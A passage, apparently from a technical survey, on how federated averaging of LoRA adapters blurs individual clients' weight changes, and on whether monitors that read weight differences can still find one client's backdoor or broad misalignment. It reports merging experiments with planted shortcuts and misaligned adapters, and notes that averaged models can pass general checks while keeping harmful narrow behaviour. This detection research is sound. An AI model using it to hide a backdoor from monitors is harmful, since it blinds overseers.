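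Unequal singular values make the decomposition unique, but its directions usually don't match the clients' own, because singular vectors are always perpendicular and the clients' directions usually aren't. Suppose client 1 uses the direction (1, 0) for input and output, and client 2 uses (0.6, 0.8). The strongest direction of their average is about (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two, with singular value 0.8. The other is about (0.45, −0.89), with singular value 0.2. A monitor on the strongest direction might well respond to both clients' behaviour, since its cosine similarity with each client's direction is 0.89, but an analyst couldn't tell from the response which client the behaviour came from.

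### What merging does to learned behaviour

The closest experiments come from model merging, where researchers combine separately fine-tuned models by arithmetic on their weights. *Task Arithmetic Through The Lens Of One-Shot Federated Learning* (Tao, Mason and colleagues, 2024) shows that a common form of merging is mathematically the same as one round of federated averaging. This form adds up the models' weight differences and multiplies the sum by a constant. When the constant is 1/N, where N is the number of models, the result is the plain average.

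Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, planted shortcuts in BERT, a small language model, while training it to classify film reviews. One shortcut made the label depend on which of two special tokens came first. When they averaged two models with different shortcuts, giving each about equal weight, the resulting model forgot both shortcuts but still classified reviews well. A shortcut that both models had learned weakened only slightly. An average of six models, each with its own shortcut, forgot almost all of the shortcuts. A single model trained on the combined data forgot only a few, so most of the forgetting came from averaging the weights rather than mixing the data.

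Zhou and Rodolà ran a more gradual test on LoRA adapters, which is closer to the federated case. Their adapters had learned to give bad medical or risky financial advice, and had also become misaligned on unrelated questions, a side effect that nobody had trained for. They mixed each adapter with a second one:

ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ)·ΔW(adapter) + λ·ΔW(other)

They rescaled the second adapter to the same norm in each weight matrix, so λ = ½ corresponds to two equally weighted clients whose changes are the same size. The table gives the share of broad misalignment that remained. For a misaligned partner, 100% is the rate expected from interpolating between the two adapters; for a benign partner, it is the rate of the undiluted adapter.

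| λ | Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | Qwen2.5-14B, benign partner | Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | Llama-3.1-8B, benign partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 51% | 86% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

With a benign partner, the behaviour disappears much faster than the weight change. At λ = 0.4, the adapter still contributes 60% of its original change, but at most a tenth of the broad misalignment remains. A linear rule like 1/N therefore describes the weights well but underestimates how much of the behaviour is lost.

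The narrow behaviour that the adapters were trained for lasted longer than the broad misalignment. For the Qwen adapter trained on bad medical advice, 37% of the narrow behaviour remained at λ = 0.4, compared with 10% of the broad misalignment. Across four adapters and seven values of λ, the gap was statistically significant in 22 of 28 cases and never significantly reversed. Zhou and Rodolà point out that someone who checks a merged model with general questions may find nothing wrong while it still gives harmful medical advice.

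Interference from the partner may not be the main cause of the loss. When Zhou and Rodolà kept a random half of an adapter's entries and added no second adapter, only 1% of the broad misalignment remained on either model. Keeping the largest half of the entries instead preserved 87% to 88%. Random deletion distorts the update as well as shrinking it, so this doesn't test shrinking alone, but it suggests that a client's behaviour can fade even when no other client's training opposes it.

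Other merging methods also cause these losses, and plain averaging is one of the milder ones. At λ = 0.1, it kept 85% of the Qwen adapter's broad misalignment, while TIES, which trims small entries and resolves sign conflicts, kept 48%. The choice of adapter to merge with can matter more than the choice of method. Without the rescaling, a 10% share of an adapter trained for retrieval removed both the broad and the narrow misalignment.

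Averaging can also miss something that joint training would have produced. Zhou and Rodolà studied adapters that answer questions about another model's internal activations. An adapter trained on two tasks together found a hidden word in 23.7% of cases. Adapters trained on either task alone stayed below 10%, and every merge of these single-task adapters scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. On Qwen3-8B, the best weighted combination of the two single-task updates accounted for only 37% of the joint update's energy. An exact average of client changes therefore differs from the weight difference of a model trained on all the clients' data, and a method that can read that weight difference may not work on the average.

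### Separating shared and private parts

In real adapters, nobody knows which part of a change is shared. Yi, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *FedLAFP*, avoid this problem by constructing a linear regression task with a known answer. Client i's ideal update is

shared part + β · (client i's own part)

The clients' own parts add up to zero, and β sets how much the clients differ. Each client trains on random inputs with slightly noisy targets. Yi and colleagues compare the average of the learned updates with the shared part. They also subtract that average from each client's update and check how well the remainder matches the client's own part.

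Exact averaging cancels the clients' own parts by construction, so if every client learned its ideal update, the average would equal the shared part whatever the value of β. Even a large difference between one client and the rest would not show in the average. In the experiment, the average matched the shared part less closely as β grew because local training was imperfect.

Yi and colleagues ran the test with LoRA and with RandLoRA, an adapter that can produce full-rank updates. With LoRA, the clients' updates were more similar and their average was closer to the shared part, while RandLoRA recovered the clients' own parts more accurately. LoRA's low rank may therefore remove some of what is specific to a client before the server receives anything. In that case, even the individual uploads would understate how much the clients' data differ.

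Their image-classification experiments give a rough sense of how much accuracy is lost to averaging itself and how much to averaging inexactly. Across four datasets and 12 clients, averaging A and B separately gave 85.22% accuracy, and a scheme that restores the exact average gave about the same, 85.15%. Adding an adapter that each client keeps private raised accuracy to 86.93%, with about the same number of trainable parameters. Part of that gain may reflect the setup, in which each client's test images had the same skewed mix of classes as its training images. Accuracy is also a poor guide to how readable the weight differences are, since two models can score the same with very different ones.

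### From two adapters to many clients

Merging two adapters uses exactly the same arithmetic as one federated round, but a real federation has more clients and usually more rounds. More clients should blur each client's changes further, as the average of six BERT models suggests. The effect of more rounds is harder to predict.

A client that takes part repeatedly can add its change each time, so ten contributions at a tenth of full strength could add up to the whole change if other clients don't undo it in between. In the limit where every client takes one small gradient step on the full weights per round, averaging the steps is the same as training on the pooled data, which preserved more shortcuts in the BERT experiment. Merging experiments might therefore overstate the loss for a small group of clients that average often. They are probably a better guide to simulations like the one by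 Zhang and colleagues, which had five clients per round. Each client there took part only once on average, at about one fifth of full strength, and the final model also included contributions from about 99 other local training runs.

Later clients also start from a model that already contains earlier clients' work. Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, tested a similar setup with an image classifier, using images with coloured or noisy patches that revealed the label. Merging two successive stages of one training run preserved more knowledge than merging two models trained in parallel. But in both cases, knowledge of a patch that appeared in only one task still degraded quickly.

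For large models, one round may approximate several, at least in overall performance. In *Revisiting Federated Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024) held the total amount of local training fixed and found that a single round performed about as well as many, particularly for models with over a billion parameters. They argue that large models have small weight changes and smooth loss surfaces, so each client's training direction stays similar from round to round. Their bound on the difference between the two procedures grows with the number of clients and training steps. It probably overstates the growth with clients, because the derivation adds up the clients' errors without dividing by their number. They measured performance on shared tasks, however, and an averaged model can do well on those while losing what only one client's model had learned.

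### Which readings would suffer first

What follows is inference from what each reading method uses.

Shrinking alone should do little harm to methods that read singular directions, because Zhong and Raghunathan's alarm uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, and Petrowitsch and colleagues rescale each direction to a fixed length before turning it into words. The danger is that these methods read only the top directions, and averaging puts every client's directions into one ranking. Suppose the clients' changes share no directions and all have the same singular values. With five clients, five directions tie for first place, and a decoder that takes the top four must miss at least one client. The alarm takes 20 directions per matrix, so it could cover the strongest direction of up to 20 clients. A weaker direction would drop out much sooner. One that ranks twelfth in a single client's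 change, like the telling direction in one of Zhong and Raghunathan's models, would fall to 23rd or 24th with only two clients. If the clients also had some directions in common, those would take the top places first.

Tests that depend on the model showing a behaviour would probably fail even earlier. When two adapters were mixed equally, the broad misalignment almost disappeared, but the directions from the adapter that caused it were still in the weights at half strength. Methods that compare outputs fall somewhere in between. In *Diff Mining*'s (2026) ranking, a small rise in a token's score can still count if words from other clients' training don't outrank it.

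The Activation Difference Lens, which reads the average shift in a model's activations on unrelated text, may be more vulnerable. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced it and found that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the readable shift. Other clients' data could have a similar effect, although each client still trains only on its own data.

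Averaging also causes problems for methods that learn from examples. Goel and colleagues trained their describing adapter on weight differences that each contained one change at full strength, whereas an average contains many weak ones. Classifiers that use the norm could fail even with only a few clients, because averaging N orthogonal changes of equal size divides the norm by √N. With four clients, the average would have half the norm of a single client's change, and such a classifier might mistake it for one client's change after less training.

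## FedIT: averaging A and B separately

FedIT, short for federated instruction tuning, is the scheme that Zhang and colleagues used in their simulation, and it is the simplest way to combine LoRA with federated averaging. Clients train both B and A, and the server averages the B's and the A's separately:

B̄ = Σ pᵢBᵢ and Ā = Σ pᵢAᵢ

The next round starts from B̄ and Ā, and the pair from the last round is the finished adapter. Each client sends and receives only one adapter per round, and clients can continue training the averaged pair directly because it still has rank r.

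Zhang and colleagues split about 15,000 instructions unevenly among 100 clients. A client had about 150 examples on average, or roughly five batches of 32, and made one pass over them in each round it joined. The server drew only a few clients per round, so any given client had a 36% chance of never taking part and thus contributing nothing to the final adapter.

GPT-4 graded answers to 20 questions and gave the federated model a total of 130.7, against 142.2 for a model trained centrally for one epoch on the whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower score partly to differences between the clients' data. The comparison can't show how much the separate averaging contributed, because the centrally trained model also learned from the data of clients that the server never selected.

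### Own terms and cross terms

Multiplying the two averages gives

B̄Ā = Σ pᵢ²·BᵢAᵢ + Σ pᵢpⱼ·BᵢAⱼ (the second sum over all i ≠ j)

Averaging A and B separately gives client i's product BᵢAᵢ a weight of pᵢ², instead of the pᵢ it has in the exact average. With ten equal clients, each client's weight drops from 10% to 1%. Besides the ten clients' own products, the update contains 90 cross terms, each combining one client's B with another client's A. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) work through this expansion for two clients in *FLoRA* and call the cross terms noise. Gupta, Shanker and Sethi (2026), in *Amortizing Federated Adaptation*, call them "chimeric", because Bᵢ and Aⱼ were trained on different data and no client learned the update their product gives.

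The expansion is correct, but it makes FedIT look worse than it is, because large cross terms are not evidence of a large aggregation gap. If all clients finish with the same A, then BᵢAⱼ equals BᵢAᵢ and FedIT produces the exact average with no error. With ten equally weighted clients, the own terms contribute 10% of that average and the cross terms contribute the other 90%.

This also limits the usefulness of a lower bound that Gupta and colleagues prove for the gap. The bound is the norm of the cross terms minus Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)·‖BᵢAᵢ‖. When all the A's are equal, it is never positive. In the two-client example it is about −0.15, although the gap has norm ½. The bound can be informative when the clients' factors have very different scales, for instance when one client has a large B and a small A and another has the reverse.

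### The gap is a covariance

A more useful formula comes from measuring each client's factors against the averages:

aggregation gap = Σ pᵢBᵢAᵢ − B̄Ā = Σ pᵢ(Bᵢ − B̄)(Aᵢ − Ā)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives four sums, Σ pᵢBᵢAᵢ, −B̄Ā, −B̄Ā and +B̄Ā, which add up to the middle expression. The identity is the usual formula for a weighted covariance, with matrices in place of numbers. For two equally weighted clients, the right-hand side reduces to ¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂).

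The gap is zero if all clients have the same A or the same B. It is also zero if they differ in both but their deviations are uncorrelated. The rows of A determine which inputs an update responds to, and the columns of B determine what it adds to the output. FedIT keeps the average of each matrix but loses information about which inputs went with which outputs in each client's update.

That could matter to someone looking for a backdoor, since a backdoor links a particular input to a particular output. If only one client has learned the link, FedIT may keep traces of the trigger in Ā and of the behaviour in B̄, but connect both to what other clients learned. This is an inference from the formula, and nobody appears to have tested it with a weight-reading method.

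### What a common start changes

Clients in a FedIT round don't choose their factors independently. They all start from the same B and A, and client i finishes with B + δBᵢ and A + δAᵢ. Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CFLORA*, expand both averages from this common start. With ⟨ ⟩ for the weighted average over clients, their result is

exact average = BA + ⟨δB⟩A + B⟨δA⟩ + ⟨δB·δA⟩

FedIT = BA + ⟨δB⟩A + B⟨δA⟩ + ⟨δB⟩⟨δA⟩

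The first three terms agree, so FedIT averages the first-order part of every client change correctly. The gap is ⟨δB·δA⟩ − ⟨δB⟩⟨δA⟩, the covariance between the clients' movements in B and in A during the round. If every client moves half as far in both matrices, its change roughly halves but the gap falls to a quarter. So after short local training, FedIT should blur a client's change only slightly more than exact averaging does.

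In the first round, B starts at zero, so the term B⟨δA⟩ vanishes. A client's changes to A then appear only in the product δBᵢ·δAᵢ, which FedIT averages incorrectly. Signals that depend on how a client adjusted its input directions are therefore probably most at risk in that round. This error does not affect what B learned against the shared A.

Ma and colleagues argue that the gap grows as clients' data become more different, may grow with the number of local steps, and compounds over rounds. Their scheme, CFLoRA, removes this gap by splitting the r components into two groups in each round. Clients train only the columns of B in one group and only the rows of A in the other. A column of B and its matching row of A therefore never change in the same round, so the product of their changes is always zero and averaging A and B separately gives the exact result. The groups change from round to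 round, which lets both matrices learn over time.

### The example with and without a common start

In the two-client example, FedIT averages the B's, (1, 0)ᵀ and (0, 1)ᵀ, to get (½, ½)ᵀ, and the A's, (1, 0) and (0, 1), to get (½, ½). The product of these averages has ¼ in every entry, whereas the exact average of the two clients' products BA is diag(½, ½).

FedIT's matrix has a single direction, (1, 1)/√2, for both input and output, which lies at 45° to each client's direction. With the exact average, an input along client 1's direction would produce (½, 0), half of client 1's response. FedIT's matrix produces (¼, ¼) instead, so half of the effect falls on an output that only client 2 had trained. The difference between FedIT's matrix and the exact average has norm ½, which is 71% of the exact average's norm of 0.71.

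Those A's are unrelated, but a common start would keep them much closer together. Suppose the B's are as before, but both clients start from A = (1, 0) and move slightly in opposite directions, to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The gap is then only 10% of the exact average's norm, or 1% of its energy. Halving the clients' movements in both matrices would reduce that 10% to 5%.

The exact average has the rows (½, 0.05) and (½, −0.05), while FedIT returns (½, 0) and (½, 0). The small gap between them is the entire second column, which was the only place where the clients' input directions differed. FedIT preserves 99% of the update as measured by energy, but loses everything that distinguished the two clients' inputs.

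The refactoring ambiguity can make the problem much worse. Reversing the signs of both B₂ and A₂ leaves client 2's product, and so its client change, the same, but it changes the averages. The table shows each matrix as its two rows.

| Clients' factors | Exact average | FedIT's update | Gap as a share of the exact average's norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated A's | (½, 0), (0, ½) | (¼, ¼), (¼, ¼) | 71% |
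| Unrelated A's, client 2's signs reversed | (½, 0), (0, ½) | (¼, −¼), (−¼, ¼) | 71% |
| Similar A's | (½, 0.05), (½, −0.05) | (½, 0), (½, 0) | 10% |
| Similar A's, client 2's signs reversed | (½, 0.05), (½, −0.05) | (0, 0.05), (0, −0.05) | 99.5% |

With unrelated A's, the reversal rotates FedIT's only direction by 90°, to (1, −1)/√2. With similar A's, FedIT loses the large part it kept before and keeps the small part it lost. An analyst who saw only the aggregate would draw opposite conclusions before and after the reversal, although each client's change is the same.

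Ordinary training should rarely produce such a reversal, because a client that starts from A = (1, 0) is very unlikely to end near (−1, 0). It would become a real risk if a client rewrote its factors before uploading them, for example by replacing them with SVD factors, whose signs are arbitrary.

Some of the loss comes from FedIT's limited rank, not from cross terms. FedIT's update has rank at most r, while the exact average of N clients can have rank up to Nr. In the two cases without reversed signs, no rank-1 matrix is closer to the exact average than FedIT's. The limit also affects any method that reads a fixed number of directions. Zhong and Raghunathan's alarm takes 20 directions from each matrix, but a rank-8 FedIT adapter has only 8, however many clients contributed.

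### Measured gaps

The most detailed measurements of the gap are in *Exact Aggregation for Federated and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma, 2024), which proposes FedEx-LoRA, a scheme that adds the gap back into the base weights. Singhal and colleagues trained rank-1 adapters on RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter language model, with three clients. After the first aggregation on a paraphrase dataset, they computed a scaled Frobenius norm of the gap for the query and value matrices in every layer.

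The gap was larger in early layers than in late ones, and larger in query matrices than in value matrices. It was also larger after 10 local epochs than after 3, as the second-order formula predicts. The differences between layers and matrix types don't follow from the algebra, which doesn't determine how far each matrix will move. If these differences hold generally, FedIT would distort value matrices in late layers least, and an analyst might start with those.

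Singhal and colleagues also tracked the gap over several rounds and datasets, using 10 local epochs. It shrank steadily, both in the first layer's query matrices and on average over all query and value matrices, probably because clients change their weights less per round as training converges. This suggests that averaging distorts a client's contribution more in early rounds than in later ones. The errors could still compound, since even small gaps can add up.

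These gaps may be smaller than those in real federations, because Singhal and colleagues gave each client a random sample of the same data. The norms also measure only the size of each gap, so we can't tell from them whether the missing part was unimportant or, as in the example with similar A's, was what distinguished the clients.

Accuracy gives some idea of whether the gap between FedIT's update and the exact average affects behaviour. Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B at rank 32 on maths problems, with one local epoch and a single aggregation. FedIT scored 56.9% on the GSM8K word problems, against 62.6% for FedEx-LoRA and 62.8% for central training. With only one round, clients trained in the same way under both federated methods, so the gap probably explains most of the 5.7-point difference between them. On Gemma-2 9B the difference was only 1.6 points. In Yi and colleagues'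 image-classification experiments, restoring the exact average made no difference to accuracy.

In *FedPA-LoRA*, Jeon, Her and colleagues (2026) compared the gaps of several schemes, again on RoBERTa-large with three clients. They gave the clients different mixes of labels and trained at rank 4 on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the first layer's query matrix, FedIT had the largest gap, followed by FedRot-LoRA, which rotates the clients' factors before averaging, and then FlexLoRA, which averages the products and then reduces the rank. Their own method, FedPA-LoRA, had the smallest gap.

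The order reversed in measurements of how much a client's B and A change between the end of one round and the start of the next. Of the three older schemes, FedIT changed them least and FlexLoRA most. FedIT therefore represents the combined update least accurately but best preserves the factors that clients trained. That helps with the sign problem, because clients' factors are more likely to stay comparable when they change little between rounds.

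### Does the gap outgrow the update as clients are added?

Wang, Shen and colleagues say that the noise becomes much larger than the real update as the number of clients increases. Whether this is true depends on what one compares. Extend the example with unrelated A's to N equal clients, each with its own input and output coordinate:

| Clients | Cross terms ÷ own terms in FedIT | Cross terms ÷ exact average | Gap ÷ exact average |
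|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 95% |
| 50 | 7 | 14% | 99% |

All the ratios compare norms. The cross terms grow relative to the own terms that remain in FedIT's update, but shrink relative to the exact average. The gap between FedIT's update and the exact average grows because the own terms lose weight, and it approaches the size of the exact average without exceeding it. FedIT therefore loses almost all of the real update when clients have nothing in common, but even then it doesn't add noise much larger than that update.

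With a common start, the covariance gives an even milder prediction. If the clients are random draws from one population and have equal weights, the expected gap is (1 − 1/N) times the population's covariance. Going from 3 clients to 50 then increases it by slightly less than half, and adding more clients barely changes it. (The norm of the gap in any one round also includes random variation, which falls as clients are added.)

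The gap can still be much larger than the exact average. The exact average is FedIT's update plus the gap, so this happens when the update and the gap nearly cancel, for instance when clients have learned opposite things. Adding clients doesn't by itself make them cancel.

Nobody seems to have measured the gap while varying the number of clients, but two papers report accuracy. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (*FedRot-LoRA*, 2026) and Jeon and colleagues both trained rank-4 adapters for RoBERTa-large on MNLI, with similarly uneven data. The table gives their accuracies in percent and includes FFA-LoRA, which has no aggregation gap because it freezes A.

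| Scheme | Zhang, Kim and colleagues: 3, 10 and 50 clients | Jeon and colleagues: 3, 10 and 50 clients |
|---|---|---|
| FedIT | 86.6, 84.9, 67.3 | 86.9, 85.8, 87.7 |
| FFA-LoRA | 86.2, 84.0, 70.1 | 85.6, 84.0, 86.0 |
| FedRot-LoRA | 87.6, 86.4, 85.9 | 86.8, 85.8, 87.8 |

At 50 clients, FedIT's accuracy collapsed in the paper by Zhang, Kim and colleagues but rose slightly in the one by Jeon and colleagues. FFA-LoRA fell by almost as much in the first paper, so something other than the aggregation gap must have contributed. Rotating the factors prevented most of the loss in the first paper but had no visible effect in the second. Zhang, Kim and colleagues report 20 local epochs per round, whereas Jeon and colleagues report 20 local updates. If both descriptions are literal, clients in the first paper trained for much longer between aggregations, which could produce larger aggregation gaps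 as well as other problems.

Differences between the three clients' data had little effect on FedIT's accuracy in the runs by Zhang, Kim and colleagues. Accuracy was 86.8% when the clients had nearly the same mix of labels and 86.6% in the uneven setting from the table. Neither paper reports how the gap itself changed, so these results don't refute the argument that more varied data increase it.

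So the claim holds for the cross terms relative to the surviving own terms. But the covariance identity doesn't support it as a general rule about the gap, and the accuracy results are inconclusive.

### Aligning the factors before averaging

FedRot-LoRA tries to remove the part of the gap that comes only from how clients write their updates. After local training, client i looks for an r × r rotation R that brings its factors close to those it received at the start of the round. In odd-numbered rounds it minimises

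‖RᵀAᵢ − A(received)‖²

and in even-numbered rounds it does the same for BᵢR and the received B. It then uploads BᵢR and RᵀAᵢ, whose product is still BᵢAᵢ. Finding the best rotation requires only the SVD of an r × r matrix, so the extra computation is small and the upload is no larger.

A full rotation can overcorrect when the received factors are a poor reference, as they may be early in training. FedRot-LoRA therefore weakens the rotation by mixing R with the identity matrix, which alone would leave the factors unchanged, and converting the mixture back into a rotation. Intermediate rotation strengths worked best in the tests, and full rotation reduced accuracy on MNLI.

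With the alignment, Zhang, Kim and colleagues measured an error 9 to 27 times smaller than FedIT's across five language tasks. On MNLI, for example, it fell from 0.0040 to 0.00015. But they tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and a lower rate would reduce a second-order gap by itself. The table of errors therefore doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the rotations.

They also tried random rotations, which leave every client's product intact but make the factors hard to compare. Accuracy on MNLI fell to 31.8%, about the same as guessing among three answers. This is the clearest evidence that the refactoring ambiguity matters in practice, since the rotations didn't alter the client changes themselves. But the test is deliberately severe, and it doesn't measure how scrambled clients' factors normally are.

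Rotations can't repair every mismatch. FedRot-LoRA allows only proper rotations, which exclude reflections. At rank 1, the only proper rotation leaves the factors unchanged, so the method could not undo the reversed signs in the example. Rotations also can't correct a difference in scale. In the example Zhang, Kim and colleagues use to motivate their method, the target product is 1. One client reaches it with B = 2 and A = ½, and another with B = 1.5 and A = ⅔. FedIT's average gives about 1.02, although both clients' products are exactly 1. Multiplying one of a client's factors by a suitable number and dividing the other by the same number would fix this, but FedRot-LoRA uses rotations because unrestricted transformations could make the factors numerically unstable.

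More importantly, alignment can't preserve differences that don't fit in the rank-r average of the clients' factors. Clients with truly different input directions still differ after the best rotation, so averaging still loses some of what distinguishes them. Alignment can only keep arbitrary differences in the factors from adding to that loss. If a server reads each upload before averaging, the rotations matter only if its method uses the raw factors. Those might become more consistent across clients, because every client has moved them towards the same reference.

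### Correcting the average afterwards

*LoRA-FAIR* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) corrects the averaged factors on the server and leaves the clients' uploaded factors unchanged. The server first averages the factors separately, as FedIT does, to get Ā and B̄, and also computes the exact average from the individual uploads. It then keeps Ā fixed and searches for an addition ΔB that makes (B̄ + ΔB)Ā as similar as possible to the exact average, with a penalty that keeps ΔB small. Clients start the next round from B̄ + ΔB and Ā.

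Keeping Ā fixed limits what the correction can recover. Every row of (B̄ + ΔB)Ā is a combination of the rows of Ā, so the corrected update still maps to zero any input that Ā maps to zero. In the example with similar A's, Ā is (1, 0). ΔB can't restore the update's second column, and the first column is already correct, so the best correction is zero and the 10% gap remains.

LoRA-FAIR's correction works when the clients use the same input direction at different strengths. Suppose the B's are unchanged but the A's are (1.1, 0) and (0.9, 0). The exact average has rows (0.55, 0) and (0.45, 0), whereas FedIT returns (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0). Adding (0.05, −0.05)ᵀ to B̄ recovers the exact average, except for a small shortfall caused by the penalty. LoRA-FAIR can restore differences in how the clients' updates change the output, provided Ā still covers the input directions involved.

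Bian and colleagues tested their method on image models, where it consistently outperformed the earlier schemes they tried. They illustrated the gap between the two ways of averaging after a single round of 50 local epochs, long enough for a second-order error to become substantial. The results support using the correction to improve accuracy, but they don't show whether it makes an individual client's change easier to identify. The algebra suggests that it wouldn't help identify differences in input directions.

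### Keeping the clients' own factors

FedPA-LoRA avoids separate averaging altogether. The server averages the products and reduces the result to a fixed rank. It sends this result back only as a reference, and each client continues training its own B and A from the previous round. The client's training objective includes a penalty,

(λ/2)·‖BᵢAᵢ − B(reference)A(reference)‖²

which pulls its product towards the shared one without overwriting its factors. This is why Jeon and colleagues found no jump in the factors between rounds.

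A FedPA-LoRA client starts each round from its own previous factors. To find what the client's training changed in that round, the server must therefore subtract the product of those factors, not the global product. If the server kept the earlier uploads, it could follow one client's training from round to round without having to separate it from the other clients' training.

A scheme could also have a very small aggregation gap because it suppressed the clients' differences before the server combined anything. Jeon and colleagues credit their scheme's low error partly to the penalty, which keeps the clients' products close to the reference. Clients that resemble each other are easier to average accurately, but they also have fewer differences to preserve. When the clients had nearly identical data, accuracy fell at the strongest penalty, λ = 10, and Jeon and colleagues suggest that such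 a penalty can restrict local learning.

The accuracy results also depend on parts that never reach the shared adapter. On MNLI with three clients, the penalty alone gave 86.7%, slightly below FedIT's 86.9%. The full method reached 90.6% when Jeon and colleagues let each client keep its factors and its own classifier, the final layer that chooses the answer. Some of what a client learned may therefore stay in its classifier, which an analyst with only the global adapter can't see.

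## FFA-LoRA: freezing A and training only B

FedIT's aggregation gap is a covariance between the clients' differences in B and their differences in A, so it vanishes when every client has the same A. FFA-LoRA (Federated Freeze-A LoRA) guarantees this by never training A. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LoRA in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, draw one random Gaussian matrix A₀, give it to every client and keep it fixed in all rounds. Clients train only B, which starts at zero as usual, and the server averages the B's:

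(Σ pᵢBᵢ)A₀ = Σ pᵢBᵢA₀

The left side is the update the server produces, and the right side is the exact average. They are equal no matter how long the clients train or how much their data differ. Uploads are also half as large, because clients never send A₀.

### Noise on one factor instead of two

Sun and colleagues wanted a scheme that works with differential privacy. A training procedure is differentially private if changing one record in the data barely changes the probability of any outcome. The parameter ε limits how much the probabilities can change, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps the length of each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise before every update. Sun and colleagues have the clients add the noise, so the server receives only noisy matrices.

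If a client trains both factors, both get noise, and the noise multiplies:

(B + ξ_B)(A + ξ_A) = BA + ξ_B·A + B·ξ_A + ξ_B·ξ_A

Doubling the noise scale doubles the noise terms ξ_B·A and B·ξ_A but quadruples ξ_B·ξ_A. Freezing A at A₀ removes every term that contains ξ_A, leaving ξ_B·A₀ as the only noise term.

It is less clear how much the noise-times-noise term matters in practice. Sun and colleagues simulated a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix at rank 8 with a noise scale of σ = 0.99 (ε = 6 in one of their settings) and found the term to be about three times as large as the noise from full fine-tuning. This is close to the ratio of norms expected if every noise entry has standard deviation σ, which is √r·σ, or 2.8. But DP-SGD divides the noise by the batch size, 200 in their experiments, and multiplies it by the learning rate before it reaches the weights. The product of two noise terms this small should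 be negligible in any single step, although noise builds up over thousands of steps. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models*, ran a similar simulation that counted all three noise terms. LoRA's total noise was smaller than that of full fine-tuning at low noise scales and larger at high ones.

The accuracy results also suggest that noise isn't the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large with three clients whose labels were unevenly distributed, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The table gives percent accuracy on MNLI and on SST-2, a sentiment task, where "LoRA" means training both factors and averaging them separately, as in FedIT.

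| Privacy | MNLI, LoRA | MNLI, FFA-LoRA | SST-2, LoRA | SST-2, FFA-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 85.1 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| ε = 6 | 39.5 | 78.8 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| ε = 1 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 92.1 | 92.5 |

With noise, LoRA fell almost to chance on MNLI, while LoRA and FFA-LoRA were nearly equal on SST-2 at every privacy level. MNLI had the most uneven data split, and LoRA was unstable on it even without noise, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points between runs, compared with 1.1 for FFA-LoRA. Freezing A probably helped partly by making training steadier.

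The noise in an FFA-LoRA upload is roughly Gaussian noise on B, so an analyst could estimate the singular values that noise alone would produce and ignore any direction weaker than that. The privacy guarantee here covers individual records, so a pattern that runs through a client's whole dataset could still be visible.

### What the frozen matrix hides

Each client's change to the weights has the form BA₀, so its rows are linear combinations of A₀'s r rows. The change maps any input perpendicular to those r rows to zero, whatever B is. This restriction applies during local training, before the server averages anything. Even a server that keeps every upload can't recover changes outside the span of those rows, because no client produced them.

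The two-client example shows the effect. Let A₀ = (1, 1)/√2, treat diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) as the changes that the clients' data call for, and let each client choose the B that brings BA₀ as close as possible to its target. They finish with

client 1: B₁ = (1/√2, 0)ᵀ, so B₁A₀ has rows (½, ½) and (0, 0)

client 2: B₂ = (0, 1/√2)ᵀ, so B₂A₀ has rows (0, 0) and (½, ½)

Each product has energy ½, half that of its target. Their exact average has ¼ in every entry, the same matrix that FedIT produced from the original example. The aggregation gap is now zero, but it is no easier to tell from the average what each client's training changed.

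Each client's upload reveals less about input directions than it does in FedIT. The server could tell from FedIT's uploads that client 1 had learned about the first input coordinate and client 2 about the second, but under FFA-LoRA both uploads have the input direction (1, 1)/√2. The server can still read the clients' distinct output directions from B₁ and B₂. How much is lost depends on the random draw of A₀. With A₀ = (1, 0), client 1 would have kept its whole change and client 2 would have learned nothing.

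In a real model, the row space of A₀ is a tiny part of the input space. If the weight matrix is d × d and A₀ has rank r, then on average r/d of a random input direction's squared length lies in the row space, since by symmetry each of d perpendicular directions gets 1/d. For r = 16 and d = 4,096, that is 0.4% of the squared length, or about a sixteenth of the length.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA*, prove a related result for linear regression at rank 1. The expected loss under FFA-LoRA is approximately

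‖b*‖² · sin²θ

where b* is the correct output vector and θ is the angle between the frozen input direction and the correct one. At 45° half of the target's energy remains unlearned, as in the example. In thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the correct one, so at rank 1 nearly everything would remain unlearned.

The surviving 0.4% could still help identify an input. Suppose a client's ideal change responds to a single vector, such as the internal vector of a trigger word. FFA-LoRA keeps only that vector's projection onto the 16-dimensional row space of A₀. An analyst who knows A₀ can project every token's vector onto the same space and compare its direction with the surviving one. The trigger would have a cosine similarity of 1, while unrelated tokens would mostly fall within about 0.25 of zero. An analyst who compared full-length vectors instead would see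 a similarity of only about 0.06 for the trigger and could easily miss it. Real changes mix many vectors, however, and nobody appears to have tried this search on an FFA-LoRA upload.

### Why training loses less than the geometry suggests

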